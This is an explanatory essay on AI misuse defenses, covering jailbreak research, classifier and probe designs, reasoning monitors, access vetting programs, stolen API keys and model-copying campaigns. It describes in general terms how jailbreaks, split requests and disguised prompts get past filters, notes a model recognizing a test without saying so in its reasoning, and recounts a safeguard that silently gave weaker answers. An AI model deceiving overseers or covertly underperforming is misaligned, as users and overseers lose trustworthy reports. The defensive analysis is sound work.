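In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI draws a much more optimistic conclusion from its tests: "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It reports that every weakness the researchers found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already run defenses against each class.

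There is plenty of evidence of neglect. DeepSeek left a public jailbreak working from one model to the next. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported that Kimi, another Chinese model, complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests made directly. One short, reusable attack raised that rate to as much as 99.4%. A provider that tested only direct requests would have thought the model was almost perfectly safe.

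Companies also respond very differently to the same kind of report. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that after his team reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak, one developer replied that fixing it was not on its roadmap. Another developer treated a similar finding as its highest priority.

Greg Gluch, a cryptographer, told Quanta Magazine that his team had asked whether anyone could make a language model safe using only external protections, without understanding how the model works inside. The magazine describes the team's answer as "a resounding no" and suggests that there will always be a way past such protections.

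These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. FAR.AI asks whether companies can block a fixed set of mostly public techniques, and the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that they can. The cryptographers ask whether a filter can stop every possible attack on every possible model, however much effort the attack takes. A company can make attacks much harder without making them impossible.

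Each side also claims somewhat more than its evidence supports. Quanta Magazine presents the theorem as covering any filter-based system, but the theorem proves only that filters cannot protect some models. FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks using only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The count therefore can't show how many honest users a company with weaker defenses would have to block to catch up.

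Gleave argued for much of a decade that attackers would keep the advantage, but he now thinks defenders can win when an attacker needs long, detailed help with something clearly harmful. Such an attack succeeds only if the model understands the harmful aim and keeps cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor detecting it. He remains pessimistic about dual-use requests, which may contain nothing suspicious.

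He also thinks a determined expert could still break OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems in weeks, while his team has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. These are rough estimates, and the UK AI Security Institute's six-hour break of GPT-5.5 suggests weeks may be too high for some attackers. Even so, the difference between hours and weeks is large, and most of the companies whose models can be broken in hours could do better.

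Neglect and inherent difficulty can both contribute to the same gap. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up much better in biology than in chemistry, according to The Cognitive Revolution, although the graders also missed more successful attacks in biology. Gleave suspects that both companies knew how to defend a subject but had not yet worked on the others. He also says that the line between safe and dangerous questions is clearer in biology. International treaties already name the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive knowledge is how to manufacture them, and much of that is ordinary industrial chemistry. More work would improve the chemistry filters, but probably not to the level possible in biology.

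A provider can apply the same reasoning to its own failures. If a competitor's system blocks the attack without turning away many more honest users, the provider needs to improve its own system. If a careful human expert who saw only that exchange would also have allowed it, retraining the filter is likely to waste money and annoy customers. The provider then needs to know more about who is asking, what else they have asked, or what they have been doing on other companies' systems.

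## Adding safeguards inside the model

The outside filters in the cryptographers' proof have no access to the model's internals, but a provider does, so it can add safeguards inside the model as well as improve its filters. It can also limit what an attacker gets when a filter blocks a request.

### Refusal training

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this works well when the requests are direct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports tests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without added classifiers, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of harmful requests and refused only 0.03% of harmless ones. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 did no better (96.94%, within the margin of error), probably because the classifiers cover only a few subjects.

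Refusal training can also help when an attacker splits a project into separate requests. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced.

Training holds up much worse against a persistent attacker. Anthropic built an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete each short hacking task. The attacker succeeded on most tasks against Opus 4.6, which had no classifiers that blocked hacking. With default safeguards on, it succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. All four models had refusal training, so most of Fable 5's advantage probably comes from its classifiers.

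Refusal training can fail because it changes a model's behavior more than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes such training as a "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second AI system can monitor that text for signs of a harmful request. This could help with disguised requests, because a model that has to decode a request may write the decoded version in its reasoning, where even a weak monitor could recognize it.

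The method depends on the reasoning being readable and complete. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's reasoning is denser, heavier in jargon and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The company also found signs inside the model that it had recognized a test when its written reasoning didn't mention one. The reasoning could leave out a harmful purpose in the same way, so harmless-looking reasoning doesn't prove that a request is safe.

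### Judging the request and the answer together

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers checked the request and the answer separately. Red-teamers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange classifier that Anthropic used to replace the two filters. It reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it.

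Anthropic compared the designs by paying red-teamers to seek answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least six answers with half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the separate filters in 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours.

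The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the separate filters. Anthropic reduced this by first screening every exchange with a less compute-intensive check, which passes only doubtful exchanges to the stronger classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads only to a second check.

Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the stronger one uses 3. If the first check sends 10% of traffic to the stronger one, the average is 1 + (10% × 3) = 1.3 units per exchange, instead of 3. With other improvements, Anthropic's two-stage system used less than a fifth as much compute as the original exchange classifier.

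This arrangement saves money, but an attack that gets past the cheap check never reaches the stronger one, so the two checks don't provide defense in depth. If the cheap check misses 2% of attacks and the stronger one misses 5% of those the cheap check flags, the system misses 6.9% (2% + 98% × 5%). Anthropic therefore set its cheap check to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its test data.

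### Using the model's own activations

The final version replaces the cheap check with a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation *a* by a learned weight *w* and adds the results to a constant *b*:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A high score means the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

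Training the probe was hard because Anthropic's labels covered whole exchanges. Two exchanges may start with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would make the probe rate the shared opening as somewhat suspicious. Anthropic instead gave the most weight to the passages the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. It also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't cause a block.

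When the probe's score is high enough, the system runs the stronger classifier and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If positive scores indicate harm, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −1 give a final score of 1.2, so a strongly positive probe score can outweigh a weakly negative classifier score.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) |
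|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then stronger classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000. The share flagged by mistake can be no higher, because the 0.05% includes any attacks the system correctly flagged. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this figure with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers. But the separate filters refused only 0.073% of traffic in the new study, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new design.

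The new approach clearly uses less computing power, but the gain in security is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and nobody got all eight answers at half the detail of an unprotected model. However, every count of vulnerabilities is small. Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the separate filters, there would be about a one in four chance that it had two or fewer of their 15 combined vulnerabilities. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a result that luck alone would produce only about one time in 20. The new approach is therefore probably more secure than the old one, but there is too little data to rank the three newer systems.

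No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Fable 5 uses the same combination of probe and classifier against hacking. In a public bounty on a similar system, about 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. The UK AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

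A classifier that catches nearly all attacks may still catch them late. In a test that involved building exploits for the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but took an average of 27 turns to do so. An attacker may be able to keep the work done before the block.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic's apps block a request to Fable 5, the company's latest Opus model, which is weaker, answers it instead. The API blocks the request and gives a reason by default, but developers can choose to have a weaker model answer it. This fallback gives honest users some help when their requests are blocked by mistake, and it limits attackers to what the weaker model can do.

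The protection depends on the gap in hacking ability between the two models. In tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 built working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. CyberScoop pointed out that Opus 4.8 would still give users impressive, though not unique, hacking abilities. The gap also changes as Anthropic replaces the weaker model. Anthropic rates the newer Opus 5 above Opus 4.8 at hacking, but still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws.

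Users complained that the classifiers were too sensitive. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. It calls the visible filters frustrating but accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use them. At launch, the filters caught almost every biology question, including everyday health questions. In August, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, but Fable 5 still passes virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

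AI researchers objected much more strongly to a restriction that users couldn't see. Under its original wording, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would give less effective help with building leading AI models, without switching models or telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies".

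In a statement that frb shared in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. Invisibility helps against attackers, who can see a visible block and try something else. But an honest engineer who gets a deliberately weakened answer can't tell it from an ordinary mistake, and may lose days by relying on it.

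The day after the release, Anthropic announced that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The company kept the restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but the restriction legitimate.

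### Removing dangerous knowledge

All these safeguards leave the dangerous ability in the model. Developers can try to keep it out by filtering the training data, or to remove it afterwards by changing the trained model, which is called unlearning.

O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dual-use biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. A milder version had a small classifier check some of the flagged documents before removing them. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did poorly on questions about dual-use biology and lost no measurable ability elsewhere.

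The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much computing for a capable attacker. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

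In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exams and was not noticeably worse at biology. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

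Unlearning takes less compute because the developer doesn't have to train a new model, but it is easier to undo. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering was ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per parameter. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead proposes moving hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the model that a developer can remove. The weaknesses of unlearning matter most for open-weight models, but a provider could also undo its own unlearning by updating or compressing a model.

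A model without dangerous knowledge can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a summary of the relevant research, the models answered the biology questions well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes harmful text, stopped the models from using the summary this way. But none of the defenses they tested held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

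### Why removal suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much dangerous biological knowledge fits that description. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that filtering is already the usual safeguard for specialized biology models. For example, the developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data.

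Hacking skill comes from ordinary programming skill. Anyone who understands a program well enough to repair it has much of what they need to attack it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. A developer could therefore remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking.

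Attempts to remove coding knowledge have had mixed results. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) found that existing methods left models practically unusable for writing code. *UNBIND* (2026) reduced the reproduction of selected pieces of memorized code by 97 to 99%, while scores on two coding tests fell by at most 1.6 percentage points, but it did not suppress a general skill. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) greatly lowered a model's scores on multiple-choice questions about offensive hacking with little other damage, but a model that fails such questions may still be able to find flaws in programs.

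ITPro reports that Anthropic tried something similar on a commercial model, experimenting with ways to "differentially reduce" the hacking abilities of Opus 4.7 during training. Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but Opus models are less capable in general, so this doesn't show that the experiment worked.

### Whether the layers fail together

Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks (10% × 10% × 10%) get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

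Real systems probably fall between these two cases. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 attacks use a method that defeats all three layers, and the layers' other misses are independent. Each layer still misses 100 attacks in total, but about 40 now get through all three instead of one. Even more will get through once attackers learn which method works, because they will stop using the others.

The best evidence that the probe is partly independent of the classifier comes from Cunningham and colleagues' tests on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. The probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and pairing a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. However, Anthropic trained the probe and the classifier on similar data, so an unfamiliar kind of attack could get past both. The probe also relies on the model's processing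 of the prompt, so a prompt that confuses the model enough to prevent a refusal might mislead the probe too.

Extra layers also add false positives. If three layers each block a different 1% of harmless requests, together they block 3%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) tested 11 defenses on older open-weight models. The most effective one cut the acceptance rate for unsafe requests on Google's Gemma 2 from 11% to zero, but it also made the model refuse more than half of a set of safe questions that contained sensitive words.

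A provider gains most from combining safeguards that use different information. Rewording a prompt can affect the model's refusals, a probe and a classifier all at once, but it can't change whether the provider has checked who the user is.

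## Controlling who can use the most dangerous capabilities

Because a hospital's penetration tester and a criminal can send identical requests, a filter has to allow both or block both. With trusted access, the provider can instead offer riskier capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic describes the difference between the two users as context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

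An identity check can confirm that someone works for a security firm, but not that a particular hospital has hired the firm. OpenAI addresses this gap with rules and legal attestations that limit approved users to testing systems they own or have explicit permission to test. A provider therefore still has to trust the people it approves.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. The program began with about 50 partners and later grew to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Anthropic said the partners had already found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws.

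When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June, Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a biology program that would give approved researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards on. A vaccine researcher doesn't need help with exploits, and unlocking one field at a time limits the damage if Anthropic approves the wrong person.

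Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the current arrangement, which began in October and has three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include Mythos models. Blanco (2026) reports in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* that Anthropic merged Glasswing into this program. Organizations that use the API or an enterprise plan can apply for any tier. Anthropic says individuals, such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, can apply for Defense Access.

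Anthropic can also let customers benefit from a dangerous capability without giving them unrestricted access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a scanning product that lets enterprise customers use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own code and get suggested patches. A product built for one task presumably gives an attacker fewer ways to misuse the model than a chat window does.

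### OpenAI's Daybreak program

In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026), OpenAI said that advanced capabilities should be broadly available to defenders, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." Its program, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, and OpenAI's most capable cyber model requires additional approval.

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
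|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing extra |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but normally not on the stronger Astra models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Fewer refusals on the Astra models too, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber approval | Selected Daybreak Red organizations | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |

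Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a hardware security key, a small physical device used to log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the company Persona carries out the identity check. The check includes a government ID and "know-your-customer" screening, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

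OpenAI reviews organizations separately. It may ask about their security expertise, the defensive work they want to do and which accounts they will use for it. It also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity community. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. Approved customers are not allowed to resell their access or use it in products for their own customers.

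OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often its models at different tiers completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all the remaining refusals must come from the model's own training. OpenAI had to train a different model to allow the advanced work. The test did not cover routine defensive work, such as investigating a break-in, where Blue may still make a large difference. It measured only whether the models responded to the requests, so the 95.0% figure doesn't mean that 95.0%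 of the exploits would work.

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, whose hacking ability it rates as Critical. The model turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help prevent accidents, but it can't show whether a researcher had permission to set that scope.

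### Stolen keys

A criminal can avoid identity checks by using the account of someone who has passed them. Customers' software usually identifies itself to a provider with an API key, a secret string of characters that it sends with each request. Anyone who obtains the key can send requests as that customer.

Anthropic reported in its September 2026 misuse report that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole AI keys from a company they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and compromised a French retail chain. The French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political and media organizations ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

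A thief can sell a stolen key, run attacks at the victim's expense, and hide behind the victim's name. The activist mixed his requests with those of the keys' real owners, which makes misuse harder to notice. In all the cases, the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers or those customers' suppliers, without breaking into Anthropic's own systems.

Some criminals steal logins by posing as sellers of cheap AI access. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered discounted access to Claude, gave its customers a different model, and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins. It then sold the logins to other resellers.

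A hardware security key would do little against the theft of API keys, because software can use an API key without anybody logging in. OpenAI says it addresses this for GPT-6 Cyber by accepting requests only from network addresses it has approved for the customer. A thief could not use a copied key from any other address, but an attacker who already controlled a machine inside the customer's network might still be able to use it.

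### Fake accounts and resellers

Since February 2026, Anthropic has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies to copy its models. It published figures for the scale of five.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fake accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
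| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 during one ten-day stretch |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

The totals cover different periods, so we can't use them to compare how fast the companies were copying. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Moonshot's traffic was much harder to pick out. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude. Spread evenly over 5,380 accounts, that would be fewer than six a day each, no more than an ordinary user might send.

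Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against operations of this size. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them and ban all of that organization's accounts together.

Copying a model can also undermine trusted access. Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if few of those answers concern biology or hacking. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. A company could therefore acquire some of the abilities that a provider reserves for vetted users without asking any question that requires vetting.

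Many of the fake accounts belong to resellers, which offer Claude to people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime bought such conversations, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own.

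When access goes through a reseller, the account holder is also not the person making the request. Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude while they thought they were using its Kimi model. One customer was probably connected to the Chinese military and was analyzing surveillance footage of a single person. Anthropic would have learned nothing about this user from even a perfect identity check on the account.

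Cloud companies and legitimate apps create a milder version of the same problem, and Anthropic handles it by checking the users itself. Someone who reaches Claude through a coding tool applies on Anthropic's verification site, through a link in the tool. Anthropic does not offer Specialized Access through such platforms. OpenAI's instructions for Amazon Bedrock list Daybreak versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, but not GPT-6 Cyber.

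### Approved users who turn hostile

An applicant who is honest when vetted may later sell access, take a bribe or use the model against a former employer. Other applicants are already criminals but have real security experience to show a reviewer. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. One of the two Chinese undergraduates whose group targeted about fifty organizations had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another.

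The risk of abuse depends on how many people are approved as well as how carefully each one is vetted. If 200 organizations each gave access to 25 employees, and one employee in 1,000 abused it, the provider would have five hostile users who had honestly passed every check. Providers can reduce this number by approving fewer people. OpenAI lets organizations restrict Daybreak to particular employees and projects, and leaves the feature off by default.

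The damage an approved customer can do also depends on which safeguards stay in place. OpenAI still blocks some requests from Daybreak Red customers, and Anthropic's 30-day storage rule covers Mythos 5 as well. A provider that removed its filters and logs for trusted customers would have almost no way to discover that one of them was misusing the model.

### What each check proves and what it costs

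Providers can ask for anything from a working email address to proof of a registered business. Stronger checks make fake accounts more expensive but also shut out more honest people.

| Check | Evidence of weakness | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Alibaba's accounts used disposable addresses | Almost none |
| Payment card | Copying campaigns used virtual, fake and stolen cards | Shuts out people without a card |
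| Government ID and selfie | Criminals have beaten automated identity checks at other kinds of company | Handing over personal documents, and no access without an accepted ID |
| Business or employer records | MiniMax operated through a shell company | Paperwork, and little use to people who work alone |

The Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies also got past identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces and stored the verified accounts for later use. It also took over sessions from victims who had completed genuine checks. Anthropic doesn't report that the group did this at an AI company, but providers that use similar automated checks should expect attempts.

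Even an imperfect ID check helps against large networks of fake accounts. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allows each person to verify only one account or organization, so a network of 5,000 verified accounts would need 5,000 identities. If a convincing false identity cost $100, the network would cost $500,000, and its owner would have to pay again after every mass ban, while a spy who needed only one account would pay $100. ID checks are therefore much better at stopping copying than at stopping a state hacking group.

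A provider can learn more about an applicant's purpose by checking the business. OpenAI may ask for a registered address, a tax number and proof that the applicant can act for the company. A criminal can register a company too, but faking a history of security work, with customers who will confirm it, is harder. Checking that history takes staff time, so it is practical for a few hundred organizations but not for every chatbot user.

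Hardware keys keep other people out of an account that the provider has already verified. However, an honest user who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose the account.

The provider can also make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed the affected individuals' access to Daybreak Blue and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. In its notice, OpenAI doesn't explain the fault or say how many people lost access.

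To limit the burden on ordinary users, Anthropic requires ID from accounts that show signs of abuse, such as reselling Claude or operating from China, Russia or Iran, and bans those that fail the check. Most customers never have to send a passport, so Anthropic knows little about who they are, and in June 2026 it had no way to verify their nationality.

### Whether the checks reduce misuse

There is some indirect evidence that careful vetting works. All seven companies in the recent copying campaigns targeted models on general sale, and Anthropic has not seen any such attempt against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The Russian-speaking group also failed to reach an unreleased Claude model.

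This evidence favors small, hand-picked programs more than ID checks for the general public. A company that needs thousands of accounts can't easily hide inside a program with about 200 partners, whatever documents the partners show. Selection isn't perfect protection either. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorized group reportedly accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch.

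Comparing misuse by verified and unverified accounts would not show whether verification reduces misuse. Verified users would probably misuse the model less even if the check had no effect, because criminals would tend not to apply. Some of those criminals would also move to another provider, which would lower misuse at one company but not overall.

A provider could test whether a new check reduces misuse by applying it to a randomly chosen half of the accounts that show the same warning signs, then comparing later misuse in the two groups. Publishing how many suspicious accounts fail an ID check would be less informative, because some people who fail are criminals and others don't want to send a company their passport.

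### Privacy and unequal access

A provider that knows a user's legal name and stores prompts can connect the person to everything they asked. This is a particular problem for security researchers who work under a pseudonym, as Pliny the Liberator does. Anthropic says that it logs every time a person looks at the stored Mythos-class data, deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and does not train models on it. OpenAI lets people who fail verification keep the access they already had. These are reasonable limits, but users have to trust the companies to follow them. Users whose Anthropic accounts look suspicious also can't keep those accounts if they refuse the check.

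Restricted access can also give large companies an advantage. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) accepts that limiting GPT-6 Cyber to vetted defenders is practical, because an open release would let attackers misuse it faster than programmers could review their code, but argues that it favors companies that can afford compliance contracts. Those companies depend on open-source software, often maintained by volunteers who have no security budget and will face the same automated attacks.

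Anthropic has answered part of this objection. Maintainers and independent researchers can apply for its Defense Access tier, and it has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) also began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, so volunteers can benefit without access to the models themselves. In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that Glasswing partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough. Somebody still has to fix what the scans find, so money and staff for open-source projects may matter more than access.

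Approval can be quick for an individual. A researcher who writes the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) said that Claude blocked them in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. One approved applicant's account is weak evidence of the typical wait.

OpenAI's strongest tools have become harder for individuals to get. In August, OpenAI said approved individuals could use Daybreak Red. It now accepts applications for that tier only from organizations, although some individuals have access as exceptions. Independent exploit researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue, but in OpenAI's August test, that tier barely changed how much advanced work GPT-5.6 Sol would do.

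The companies also gain influence over an industry in which they have customers and, increasingly, products of their own. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A firm that gets GPT-6 Cyber six months before its rival could find flaws that the rival can't. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Published criteria and an independent appeal would make the companies' power over access easier to accept, but impostors could use detailed criteria to learn what to fake.

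Without selective access, most defenders may have no access at all. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were already having a high share of their requests refused. Trusted access is clearly better than a general block for defenders who qualify, and no worse for those who don't, except that their competitors may now have better tools.

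People in some countries can't apply for Daybreak because OpenAI doesn't offer it in every region and accepts IDs only from countries and territories on its list. Anthropic says it intends to keep adding organizations outside the United States, which would help a national power company more than a lone researcher. Hardware keys and paid plans also take a larger share of income in poorer countries. Defenders in excluded countries have no legitimate way to get these tools, though criminals there can still buy stolen access keys.

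## Watching accounts over time

An identity check usually happens once, but a provider can keep learning about a customer from the account's later activity. Account-level monitoring looks for misuse across many requests, sessions or accounts. It can help a provider notice stolen keys, approved users who turn hostile, and projects that attackers have split into harmless-looking pieces.

### From a log to a flag

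Monitoring starts with a log of each account's prompts and the model's answers. Providers also hold payment details and network addresses, which can help them link several accounts to one person.

Automated systems then search these records. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. The systems analyze how users behave as well as what they write.

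A single flag rarely proves much, so the provider has to combine them. The simplest way is to count them. Suppose a filter flags 1% of an ordinary user's requests and 10% of an attacker's. Over 100 requests, the ordinary user will average one flag and the attacker ten. If the provider investigates every account with at least five flags, it will pick up about 98% of such attackers and only 0.3% of ordinary users, without any improvement to the filter.

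Some signs of misuse appear only across many messages. A customer's key may suddenly send ten times its usual traffic, or 50 new accounts may ask for parts of the same program. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute recommended that defenders look for suspicious patterns across traffic instead of relying on checks of single interactions.

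A log also lets a provider find jailbreaks it missed. A provider that learns of a new jailbreak a week after someone first used it can search the stored conversations for everyone who has used it.

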